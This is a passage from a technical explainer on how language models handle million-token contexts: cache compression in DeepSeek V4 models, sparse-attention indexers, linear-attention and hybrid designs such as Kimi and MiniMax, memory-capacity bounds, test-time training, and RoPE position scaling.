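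Prefill needs only half as many active parameters as decode because of a design called the causal encoder-decoder. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer makes keys and values from its own input, so a prompt token has to pass through every layer to fill the cache. In V4.1-Flash, the long-range cache entries for the upper 20 layers come directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there.

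The recent window complicates this because each upper layer builds its window from its own input. When the model starts writing, those layers need entries for the last 128 prompt tokens. The entries in layer 40 depend on tokens up to 128 places further back in layer 39, and the same dependence repeats in each upper layer below, so an exact calculation would run 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens through the upper half. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and leaves earlier tokens out of their windows. The first of these 128 tokens therefore have too little local text in their windows, and the results are approximate.

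DeepSeek uses the same shortcut to rebuild the lower layers' windows when it reloads a saved cache, so it no longer has to keep them in long-term storage, where they used to take up nearly half the space. Saved caches are now an eighth the size of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek says both shortcuts cause negligible loss of quality, and it simulated the upper-layer shortcut in later training so that the model could adapt.

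| Model | Main precision of the cache | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 bits | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 bits | 86 KB | 86 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 bits | 9.9 KB | 9.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 bits | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 bits | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

In practice V3.2 and V4-Pro also run with lower precision, which about halves Pro's figure.

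Even at 4 bits each, the 552 billion parameters in V4.1-Flash's main network would take 276 GB, about 300 times as much as one user's million-token cache. For Llama 2 70B, the cache was more than twice the size of the weights. One user's long context now needs very little memory compared with the model, but a provider with hundreds of such users on one server still has to divide the memory between the weights and the caches.

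### What pooling loses

DeepSeek changed the training data, model size and attention design at the same time, so its benchmark scores can't show how much the compression hurts performance. *Periodic Weak Spots* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The model pools a group of tokens before any later question about them arrives, and the team found that the chance of recovering a detail can depend on where it falls within its group.

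In one test, the base version of V4-Flash received a piece of DeepSeek's own code in which the correct next token was "8". A comment above the code contained a row of equals signs, which was lengthened one token at a time. This shifts the code relative to the group boundaries without changing it. At 8 of 16 lengths, the model ranked an incorrect "32" above "8". The answer switched every two tokens, so the pattern repeated every four. An older DeepSeek model without pooling ranked the wrong answer higher on only 4 of 64 such inputs, and by very small margins.

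The researchers then measured retrieval with 128,000-token prompts. Each prompt contained 16,000 pairs of a key and a value and asked for the value of one key near the middle. Accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by up to 40 percentage points in the V4 family. Post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant, narrowed the gap, but it remained large in the V4 models. V4.1-Flash, which pools at most two tokens, had the smallest gap.

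The team trained small models from scratch, with and without pooling, to check that pooling was the cause. The models were based on the design of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The gap between positions reached 78 points with pooling but never exceeded 6.1 with full attention. Average scores can hide this problem. One pooled model nearly matched its full-attention counterpart in mean accuracy and loss, but at its worst position it was right 9.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the full-attention model.

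When the researchers disabled attention heads one by one, different heads mattered for different positions in a pooled group of tokens. Some heads had learned to take most of their information from the same one or two positions every time, although one would expect pooling to blur all the tokens about equally. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that this happens because a blend of several tokens matches any later query only weakly. While the query is unknown, a head does best to keep one token's key and the next token's value and discard the rest. Training can lead several heads to the same position and leave other positions poorly covered.

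Lists of arbitrary pairs are a harsh test because a lost value can't be inferred from the rest of the text, but ordinary documents often repeat important information. In some of the small-model comparisons, the pooled models even had higher average accuracy. Pooling seems to make recall uneven more than it reduces average recall, and the risk is greatest for a detail that appears only once and has to be exact, such as an account number.

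### What the indexer misses

Even a perfect indexer leaves out some useful information. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) tested an older model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with ideal selection of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly, and the increase grew with context length, from 0.18% at 8,000 tokens to 1.03% at 32,000.

A real indexer adds errors of its own, especially on texts longer than those it was trained on. An indexer trained on 32,000-token texts found 73% of the right tokens at that length but only 34% on longer texts. Another, trained on 8,000-token texts, broke down at 16,000. Both the indexer and the main network of a sparse model therefore need training on long texts.

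Average prediction error is as poor a guide to reasoning as it is to retrieval. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems while limiting how many past tokens each attention head could read. With a limit of 64 tokens and an ideal selector, which inspects every key before choosing, the model solved 56% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard collection, but none of the harder problems from the 2026 AIME competition. Hwang's practical selector matched full attention on AIME once the limit reached 512 tokens.

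How much a model must read therefore depends on how hard the problem is, and below a certain amount, good selection doesn't help. DeepSeek's 512 or 1,024 entries would be enough for this case, but the model's solutions were at most about 39,000 tokens long, far short of a million.

A harder case is evidence that becomes relevant only later in the reasoning. Suppose page 3 of a contract contains an exception for foreign buyers, and the model infers only after thousands of tokens that the buyer is foreign. The exception is still in the cache, and the indexer rescores every entry for each new token, so it can still select the exception, but only if the current token's vector contains a cue that matches it. Everything the model wrote before that point may also rest on computations that left the exception out.

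*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) calls these two problems local error, which comes from skipping an entry at the current step, and inherited error, which comes from keys and values computed under sparse attention at earlier steps. It compares the predictions of full and sparse attention after the same text and finds that they differ most where the model was already uncertain under full attention. These are probably the points where a wrong token is most likely to change the direction of the reasoning. The paper also reports that sparse attention makes solutions longer and less accurate.

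The FlashMemory experiment, which added a second selector to V4-Flash, is the closest test of late relevance in DeepSeek-V4. Every 64 tokens, this selector predicts which entries the model will need for the next 64 and loads them into the chip's memory. The regular indexer can then choose only from the loaded entries and those of the most recent text. The heavily compressed layers, which have no indexer, still read all their entries. On three sets of long-context tests, the modified model averaged 77.5% with only 13.5% of the cache loaded, compared with 76.9% for the original.

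Accuracy fell from 76% to 48% on another test, MRCR, which asks for one particular passage among several very similar ones in a long conversation. When Wang and colleagues instead loaded the half of the entries that receive the most attention in the original model, accuracy fell by only about 2%. So the large loss came mostly from selecting the wrong entries.

Predicting 64 tokens ahead may be one reason for the collapse, but the researchers also blame the selector's coarse matching, its separate training and their decision to leave the indexer's keys unchanged. V4's own indexer, which makes a new selection for each token, might do much better. The experiment shows that a method can score well on average on common tests and still collapse on a task that needs many parts of the context. Everyday use would rarely reveal this. In the usage logs the team examined, the last 8,000 tokens were enough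 to answer more than 90% of requests with over 64,000 tokens of context.

### Other designs of 2026

Several groups have tried to reduce the resources the indexer needs. Pan and colleagues report that at 512,000 tokens, V4-Flash's indexer keys take up 7.2 times as much of the chip's memory as the entries stored there, if a provider keeps 4,096 entries per layer on the chip and moves the rest to the server's ordinary memory. Their system, LeanSparse, searches compact approximations of the keys first and fetches the originals only for promising candidates. It can serve nearly three times as many users at 950,000 tokens as an earlier system.

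A faster search may miss entries that the full indexer would have chosen. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measured this on V4-Flash with inputs of about a million tokens. Its method recovers 91% of the full indexer's choices, compared with 76% for an older method using the same number of candidates.

Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, use a router instead of an indexer. In their design, called NaMoH, the router sends each token to a few of the attention heads, and each head stores and reads only the tokens it receives. If each token goes to 8 of 32 heads, the cache is a quarter of the size needed for 32 ordinary heads. Each new token reads about a sixteenth as many entries, because it uses a quarter of the heads and each of those holds about a quarter of the text.

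Both quantities still grow in proportion to the context, and at a million tokens each head would read about 250,000 entries. The router also assigns each token to its heads before any later question arrives, so a query sent to other heads can't reach that token in the same layer. Fu and colleagues report better accuracy than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but they tested only models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek's.

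*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the long list of entries with a tree. Every 16 tokens have a summary, every 16 summaries have another summary, and so on. For a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the search starts with 4,096 summaries that each cover 256 tokens. The model opens the best 256, which gives 4,096 smaller summaries of 16 tokens each, then opens the best 256 of those and reads the 4,096 tokens inside. The model also attends to the summaries it doesn't open, so attention covers every part of the text at least roughly. Doubling the context to two million tokens adds only one level to the tree, so the computation grows with the logarithm of the length.

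The design also shortens the distances the model has to handle by numbering the candidates at each level consecutively and skipping the text between them. No candidate is ever more than 4,095 places away, so a model trained on short texts never has to process an unfamiliar distance. The researchers converted Qwen3-4B with training texts of only 32,000 tokens and tested it on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that mostly involve finding and tracking information. At 32,000 tokens, the converted model scored 94.7, about the same as full attention. At a million tokens, it scored 60.5, while the best alternative, full attention with a different method of limiting distances, scored 40.0. DeepSeek Sparse Attention with that same method scored 36.8.

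In further experiments on the design, using ordinary position numbers and a common method for stretching them reduced the score at a million tokens to 1.9. Removing the unopened summaries lowered the average score across lengths from 131,000 to a million tokens by only about two points.

None of the models in this comparison had trained on texts longer than 32,000 tokens. The result shows that the tree extends a short-context model better than the alternatives do, but not how it would compare with a model like DeepSeek-V4, which trained at full length. The average at a million tokens also combines very different scores, including 95 on following chains of variable assignments, 23 on finding the most common words and 6 on questions that combine two documents. These scores are rough because each task had only 16 examples.

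The tree reduces reading time but not storage. The cache for a million tokens still takes 137 GiB, most of which has to be kept in the server's ordinary memory.

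## Fixed-size memories and hybrid models

Every design so far, including the tree, stores something for each token or small group of tokens, so its cache grows with the input. A model can avoid this growth by keeping a memory of constant size and updating it with each token. Recurrent neural networks worked this way long before the Transformer. Their modern successors, linear attention and state-space models, are much easier to train on parallel hardware, and several large models of 2026 use them in most of their layers. However, a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information.

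### Attention as a matrix memory

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains. The weight of an earlier token is then just the dot product of its key with the current query, which makes it possible to rearrange the sum:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_{j\le t}v_jk_j^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

The term $v_jk_j^{\top}$ is a matrix that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The query no longer appears inside the sum, so the model can add up the matrices as it reads:

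$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

After this step, the model can discard the token's key and value. In Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the state of each such head is a 128 by 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary head of the same dimension. At a million tokens, the ordinary head's cache would be about 16,000 times larger than the matrix.

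To look up a stored item, the model multiplies the matrix by a query that matches the item's key. If all keys have length one, the result for key $k_i$ is

$$S\,k_i=v_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

The second term is interference from the other items. It disappears if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but 128 dimensions allow at most 128 such keys. Random keys overlap by about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, and the interference from $n$ items is about $\sqrt{n/128}$ times as large as a single value. It is as large as the value being retrieved when there are 128 items, and ten times as large when there are 12,800. Softmax attention has much less interference because the exponential magnifies differences between scores. A token that scores 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight.

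### Gates and the delta rule

Suppose a text gives the price of apples as 10 and the price of pears as 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is one number and each key has two entries, (1, 0) for apples and (0.6, 0.8) for pears. The dot product of the keys is 0.6, so they overlap considerably.

With plain addition, the state after both prices is 10 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (13, 4). The model then reads 13 for apples instead of 10, and 13 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 11 for pears instead of 5.

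The delta rule first checks what the state already returns for the new key and then writes only the correction:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The learned write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the example uses 1. After the first price, the state is (10, 0), which returns 6 for pears. The correct price is 5, so the correction is −1 and the new state is (10, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (9.4, −0.8). This returns 5 for pears and 9.4 for apples. If the price of apples later drops to 7 in the text, the delta rule replaces the old price, while plain addition adds the new price to the old one.

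| | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prices | 10 | 5 |
| Read after plain addition | 13 | 11 |
| Read after the delta rule | 9.4 | 5 |
| Correct prices after the change | 7 | 5 |
| Read after plain addition | 20 | 15.2 |
| Read after the delta rule | 7 | 3.56 |

With the delta rule, the most recent write is always exact, but it alters the values retrieved for older items whose keys overlap with the new one. The state (10, −1.25) would return both original prices correctly, but a single pass through the text doesn't reach it.

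With a third key, even the best possible state can fail. If plums have the key (0, 1), the key for pears is 0.6 times the key for apples plus 0.8 times the key for plums, and the matrix combines their values in the same proportions. A state that correctly returns 10 for apples and 5 for plums must therefore return 10 for pears, whatever their real price. In a head with 128 dimensions, the 129th key at the latest is a combination of earlier keys in this way.

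Gates address the problem from another side, by making the state forget. Before each write, the model multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 1, so old items fade and leave room for new ones. Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model, amounts to linear attention with such a gate and no delta rule. Gated DeltaNet combines the gate with the delta rule. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), has a separate gate for each entry of the key. With the notation of *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which describes converting a small Qwen model to KDA, the update is

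$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

The gates $\alpha_t$ shrink each column of the state by its own factor. The part in brackets then removes what the state returns for the new key, and the last term writes the new value.

A gate must stay very close to 1 to keep anything for long. In the converted Qwen model, the gates started with a median half-life of 6.3 tokens, so about 1/60,000 of a typical write would remain after 100 tokens. A gate has to average 0.9999993 to retain half of a write after a million tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA layers therefore mainly hold recent information early in training. The model has to learn which information to keep longer.

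### What a fixed number of bits rules out

A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different values. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it cannot tell them apart afterward. Suppose the model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $M$ and must then copy them. There are $M^n$ possible texts but at most $2^B$ states to copy from, so the share of texts that the model copies correctly is at most

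$$\frac{2^B}{M^n}$$

Once the text contains more than $B$ bits, each further token divides this share by $M$. Training can't help, because the weights contain no information about random tokens. The same reasoning applies to any list of arbitrary facts, such as account numbers, if any of them may be needed later. A standard Transformer doesn't face this limit because its cache grows with the text. It can copy by using an attention head to find where the last few tokens occurred before and read the token that came next.

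The limit is looser than it may seem. The converted Qwen model has 21 KDA layers with 16 heads each. Their states hold 5.5 million numbers in total, or 88 million bits at 16 bits per number. A random token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, so by this count the state could hold five million random tokens. No such model comes near that, because each head reads its state through dot products in only 128 dimensions, and stored items interfere with one another long before the state reaches its capacity in bits.

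### How much of a text a model needs to keep

Random tokens are the worst case for a fixed-size memory. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model only needs to keep the information that helps predict the rest of the text. In *L²M* (2025), Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues estimated how much information that is and derived a condition on the size of the memory.

They split a text of $L$ tokens into a first half $X$ and a second half $Y$ and considered the mutual information between them:

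$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the second half, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty left after reading the first half. A relaxed form of a conjecture from 1990 holds that their difference grows as $L^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. To test this, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to approximate the true statistics of language, comparing the probabilities it gave to the second part of a text with and without the first part. On Wikipedia and on books published before 1919, the result followed a power law across thousands of tokens. In the fits for unequal splits, the exponent ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the texts and the estimation method.

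The link to memory takes three steps. A model's predictions for the second half depend on the first half only through its stored state $z$ and the current token. The state therefore has to carry all the mutual information that the model captures. A state with $\dim(z)$ numbers of limited precision can carry only a proportional number of bits, so

$$I(X;Y)\le C\cdot\dim(z)+\log M$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the left side grows as $L^\beta$, the state must grow at least as fast. A standard Transformer meets this condition automatically because its cache grows in proportion to $L$. A model with a fixed-size state meets it only if the developer enlarges the state for longer texts, which usually means building a larger model. With the measured exponents, going from 4,096 tokens to a million would require a state 28 to 100 times as large. The trade-off between context and model size then returns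 in another form: a longer context no longer takes room away from the weights but demands more of them.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the power law continues at lengths far beyond those measured and that the model should capture all the mutual information. The growth rate is also a poor guide to when a given model's state will become too small. If the steepest fitted curve held up to a million tokens, the two parts of the text would share about 240,000 bits, or 30 KB. The state of the small converted Qwen model is over 300 times as large. The researchers believe their method underestimates the exponent, but the error would have to be large to close that gap. The theorem shows that a fixed-size state must be too small at some length, but it doesn't show that this happens by a million tokens.

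Their experiments show a weakness in state-space models at much shorter lengths. They trained versions of GPT-2, a Transformer, and of the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2 on artificial sequences with the same kind of long-range dependence as language. They knew the true probabilities for these sequences, so they could measure each model's error exactly. GPT-2's error stayed level as the sequences grew to 4,096 positions. The smaller Mamba models got worse, and only much larger ones matched GPT-2 at the full length.

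On books, a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and a Mamba with 130 million did about equally well early in a 4,096-token passage, but GPT-2 did better later. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba with 790 million at the start but matched it by the end. *L²M* stresses that this doesn't make Mamba the worse design, since a larger Mamba may still run more efficiently than a smaller Transformer. The paper also tested only models without the delta rule, so newer designs that use it may make better use of their state.

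### Lower bounds on compressing the cache

In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) proved that no method can shrink a Transformer's cache to a fixed size while keeping its attention outputs about the same for arbitrary inputs. With $n$ tokens and keys of $d$ entries, any such method needs memory proportional to $nd$ bits, provided that $d$ is at least a constant times $\log n$.

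The proof treats a compressed cache as a message. Alice has a table of $n$ rows with $d$ random bits each, and Bob wants to know one bit, but Alice doesn't know which. By a classic theorem, if Alice can send only one message, its length must be proportional to the size of the table. Alice gives the compression method $n$ tokens whose keys are nearly at right angles to each other and whose values are the rows of her table, then sends Bob the resulting memory. Bob queries it with the key of the row he wants, multiplied by a large number. Softmax puts nearly all the weight on that row, and Bob reads off his bit. Since the memory served as the message, it can't be smaller than the theorem allows.

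The result still holds if the method is allowed to be somewhat inaccurate and to fail one time in ten. It also holds when each query needs only a few tokens, as long as those tokens aren't known in advance. This is the formal version of the observation that sparse attention reduces how much data is read but not how much must be stored.

Bob's query matches one key almost perfectly, which rarely happens in real models. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, asked how much a more realistic assumption would help. They considered methods that keep a sample of the tokens, chosen before the query arrives, and drop the rest. They measured the similarity between a query and a key by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. If all cosines lie between $a$ and $b$, both close to zero, the number of tokens to keep is roughly

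$$e^{(b-a)R^2},\qquad R^2=\frac{r_k\,r_q}{\sqrt d}$$

where $r_k$ and $r_q$ are the largest lengths of the keys and queries. The reason is that no token can take more than a limited share of the attention, so a random sample represents the whole fairly well. In this range, choosing tokens at random is close to the best possible method. This helps explain why random selection does surprisingly well in practice.

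Typical lengths are 15 to 20 with $d=128$, so $R^2$ is between 20 and 35. The older worst-case formula, $e^{R^2}$, gives a required sample of at least 400 million tokens, far more than any context contains. With the cosines that the team measured in three models of about 8 billion parameters, the exponent falls to about $0.6R^2$. Ignoring a large constant factor, the required sample is then around 150,000 tokens at the low end of the range and more than a billion at the high end. A small sample is therefore not guaranteed to be enough, even with the measured cosines.

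The measured range also leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of cosines at each end. In a million-token context, that could exclude about 1,000 strong matches for a query, and a question about one detail, such as an account number, depends on such a match. Random sampling may therefore preserve the average output of attention but lose that detail. The bound covers only methods that drop tokens, not those that store every token in fewer bits.

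### Why hybrids keep some full attention

Models that rely entirely on fixed-size states do worse than Transformers at finding details in long texts and at learning from examples in the prompt, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). The usual remedy is a hybrid model, in which most layers have a fixed-size state and a few have attention over the whole context. The attention layers keep an entry for every token, so exact details remain available. Because the cache of these layers grows with the text, a hybrid also satisfies the *L²M* condition. If one layer in four has full attention, the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be if every layer did.

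Some developers instead combine linear layers with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this keeps memory constant at any length. But no part of the network stores distant text token by token, so the limits on fixed-size states apply to the whole model.

Linear layers are faster than softmax attention only on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens, according to the same paper, because updating and reading the matrix takes as much work as reading a small cache.

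### The Kimi, Qwen and Nemotron hybrids

The best public comparison between a hybrid and full attention is in Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, in which three of every four layers use KDA and the fourth uses multi-head latent attention. They used the same recipe to train a second model with latent attention in every layer. The hybrid did better in all their evaluations, needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

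The hybrid even did better on short inputs, where a design that saves resources on long contexts might have done worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, *Kimi Linear* reports 51.0% for the hybrid, 47.2% for full attention and 47.9% for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. The gap between the two hybrids suggests that KDA's finer gates account for much of the gain.

Moonshot then used the design in a far larger model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token window. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of latent attention. In August, SemiAnalysis called it the leading open model. A hybrid can therefore compete at the largest scale, but nobody has trained a K3 with full attention to show how the fixed-size layers help or hurt it.

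The next version, K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026 and keeps the 69 KDA layers. The other 24 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, and still store every token. If each of those 24 takes as much memory as a layer of V3.2, the cache for a million tokens is about 34 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses pooling in every layer, needs 9.9 GB, so pooling saves more memory here than removing the cache from three-quarters of the layers.

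Other developers have settled on similar proportions:

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Layers that can reach the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 3 in 4, KDA | 1 in 4, latent attention |
| Kimi K3 | 69, KDA | 24, latent attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69, KDA | 24, sparse attention |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, softmax attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | none | all 62, softmax attention |

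*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Qwen layout. It also covers Nvidia's Nemotron-H family, which uses Mamba-2 and places its attention layers at irregular intervals. According to Raschka, GLM-5.3-Flash, another recent open model, combines KDA with latent and sparse attention.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved from hybrid models to full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M1 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M1 had 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion were active, according to systems-analysis.ru. In October 2025, the company released M2, a smaller model with full attention in every layer. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

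Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in a blog post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* When the company was developing Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and the long-context test LongBench. At a larger scale, however, Sun writes that it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". A multi-hop task requires several linked steps, such as finding who signed a contract and then looking up that person's employer elsewhere in the text.

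The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't found. Measuring performance reliably on harder reasoning tasks also takes far more computation.

Sun doesn't explain why multi-hop reasoning suffered. One possible reason is that each step needs a lookup that depends on the previous result. In a model with full attention, any later layer can make the next lookup. In a hybrid, the next lookup may have to wait for the next attention layer, and there may not be enough attention layers for every step.

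The software for linear attention was also immature. Sun lists three problems:

- **Precision:** linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
- **Saved prompts:** a matrix state blends everything read so far, so a provider can reuse it for a new prompt only after saving a copy at the right point.
- **Speculative decoding:** a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If a guess is wrong, the program can delete its cache entries, but it has to restore an earlier copy of a matrix state.

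Sun expected all three to be solvable, and engineers have since made progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes reusing saved prompts with a recurrent state as a main challenge in serving K3, and vLLM supported the model on the day its weights were released.

The quality problem is harder to judge, because Sun gives no scores. Lightning Attention lacks the delta rule, so MiniMax's experience may not carry over to KDA or Gated DeltaNet. Still, it weakens the evidence from the Kimi Linear comparison, because MiniMax's hybrids also matched full attention on standard tests at a small scale and showed the deficit only later. K3's success is stronger evidence, since a model with a severe reasoning deficit would be unlikely to lead the open models.

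MiniMax also tried a cheaper approach, taking a model pretrained with full attention and continuing its training with a sliding window in some layers or heads. Performance fell noticeably as the context grew. Sun's explanation is that heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly move their function elsewhere. Leaving those heads unchanged would require identifying them all, which the team found nearly impossible.

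MiniMax is still pursuing attention that needs less compute. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, a blog post by a developer of hybrid models, tscholak (2025) argues that readers were wrong to take Sun's post as a verdict against such attention. For its next generation, M3, MiniMax chose sparse attention instead of going back to a fixed-size memory (VentureBeat, *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, May 2026).

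### Models that learn while they read

Besides a growing cache or a matrix state, a model can use its own weights as memory. In test-time training, the model keeps learning as it reads the prompt. It predicts each next token and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error. After a long document, those weights contain a compressed version of it.

The delta rule is a small-scale form of test-time training. The squared error of a lookup, $\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t-v_t\rVert^2$, has gradient $(Sk_t-v_t)k_t^{\top}$ with respect to the matrix, and one step of size $\beta_t$ against that gradient is the delta rule. The update for the price of pears, which changed the state from (10, 0) to (9.4, −0.8), was therefore one training step on one example. Test-time training can also update much larger parts of the network, and it can train directly on predicting text instead of on matching keys to values.

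*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a version called TTT-E2E, which trains the starting weights to predict well after the updates made during reading. Ordinary training produces weights that predict well without those updates. The paper compares models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E's prediction error improved in the same way as full attention's, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. TTT-E2E's time per token stayed constant, and at 128,000 tokens it was 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100.

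Unlike the matrix memories, this method kept up with full attention in average prediction at that length. The updated weights have a fixed size, so *L²M* counts test-time training among the fixed-size states. The weights have more room than a set of 128-by-128 matrices, but the limit on copying random text exactly still applies.

Test-time training also reduces the advantage of serving many users from one server, because it adapts some of the model's weights to each user's document. The provider has to store a separate version of those weights for each user, and the chips have to read each version, as they do with each user's KV cache.

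## Training a model to read a million tokens

A model must learn to use its memory over long distances, whichever kind of memory it has. Training on million-token sequences from the start would be slow and expensive, and few documents are that long, so developers usually train on shorter sequences first and lengthen them later. A model that has seen only short sequences tends to fail on long ones, largely because of how most models encode position.

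### Rotary positions

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. It splits the $d$ entries of a query or key into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $p$, pair $n$ turns by the angle $p\,\omega_n$, where

$$\omega_n=B^{-2n/d},\qquad n=0,\dots,\tfrac d2-1$$

Many older models used a base $B$ of 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly.

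Because queries and keys rotate in the same way, their match depends only on the distance $m$ between the two tokens. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the score is

$$S(m)=\sum_{n}|q_n|\,|k_n|\cos(m\,\omega_n+\varphi_n)$$

where $|q_n|$ and $|k_n|$ are the lengths of pair $n$ in the query and key, and $\varphi_n$ is the angle between them before rotation. In "Maria dropped the cup and it broke", "cup" is two places before "it". Over that distance the fastest pair turns by 115 degrees, and the slowest, with a head dimension of 128, by about a hundredth of a degree.

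At this head dimension, the slowest pair turns by $10{,}000^{-126/128}$, or about 0.000115 radians, per token, so a full turn takes about 54,000 tokens. If the training sequences have 4,096 tokens, the pair turns by at most 27 degrees in training, or 7.5% of a full turn. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, the angle is 217 degrees, far beyond that range. Suppose $\varphi_n$ is zero for this pair. In training, its cosine always lay between 0.89 and 1, so the pair raised the score. At the new distance, the cosine is −0.80, and the same match lowers the score. Of the 64 pairs, 18 don't complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens and can cause this kind of error.

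### Slowing the rotation

One remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the longer text into the range of positions the model was trained on. In an example from *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), a model trained on 6 tokens has to read 12, so interpolation halves every position number. In general, it divides each $\omega_n$ by the ratio of the new length to the old. For an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the ratio is 8, and the slowest pair again turns by at most 27 degrees. But the fastest pair now turns by only 7 degrees per token instead of 57, which makes neighboring positions harder to tell apart.

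*YaRN* (2023) avoids most of this loss by interpolating some pairs more than others. As *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) explains, the method divides the original context length by the number of tokens each pair needs for a full turn, which gives the number of turns the pair makes in that length. Pairs that turn many times keep their speed, since training covered all their angles. YaRN fully interpolates the slowest pairs and partly interpolates those in between.

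Raising the base has a similar effect. The first pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base, and a larger base slows each later pair more than the one before. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes 2.6 million tokens to make a full turn. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, all 18 slow pairs stay within the angles they covered in training at 4,096 tokens. The model still needs some training on longer texts to adapt to the new speeds.

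*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum RoPE base for each context length. It finds that a model with a smaller base may have a low average prediction error but still fail to retrieve distant information.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes a deeper conflict that slower rotation doesn't remove. Fast pairs let a head distinguish neighboring positions, but over long distances their contribution to the score fluctuates almost like random noise. If that contribution is large, a query about a country may score "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. If it is small, the head can't tell one position from the next. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys in one head can't avoid both problems beyond some length.

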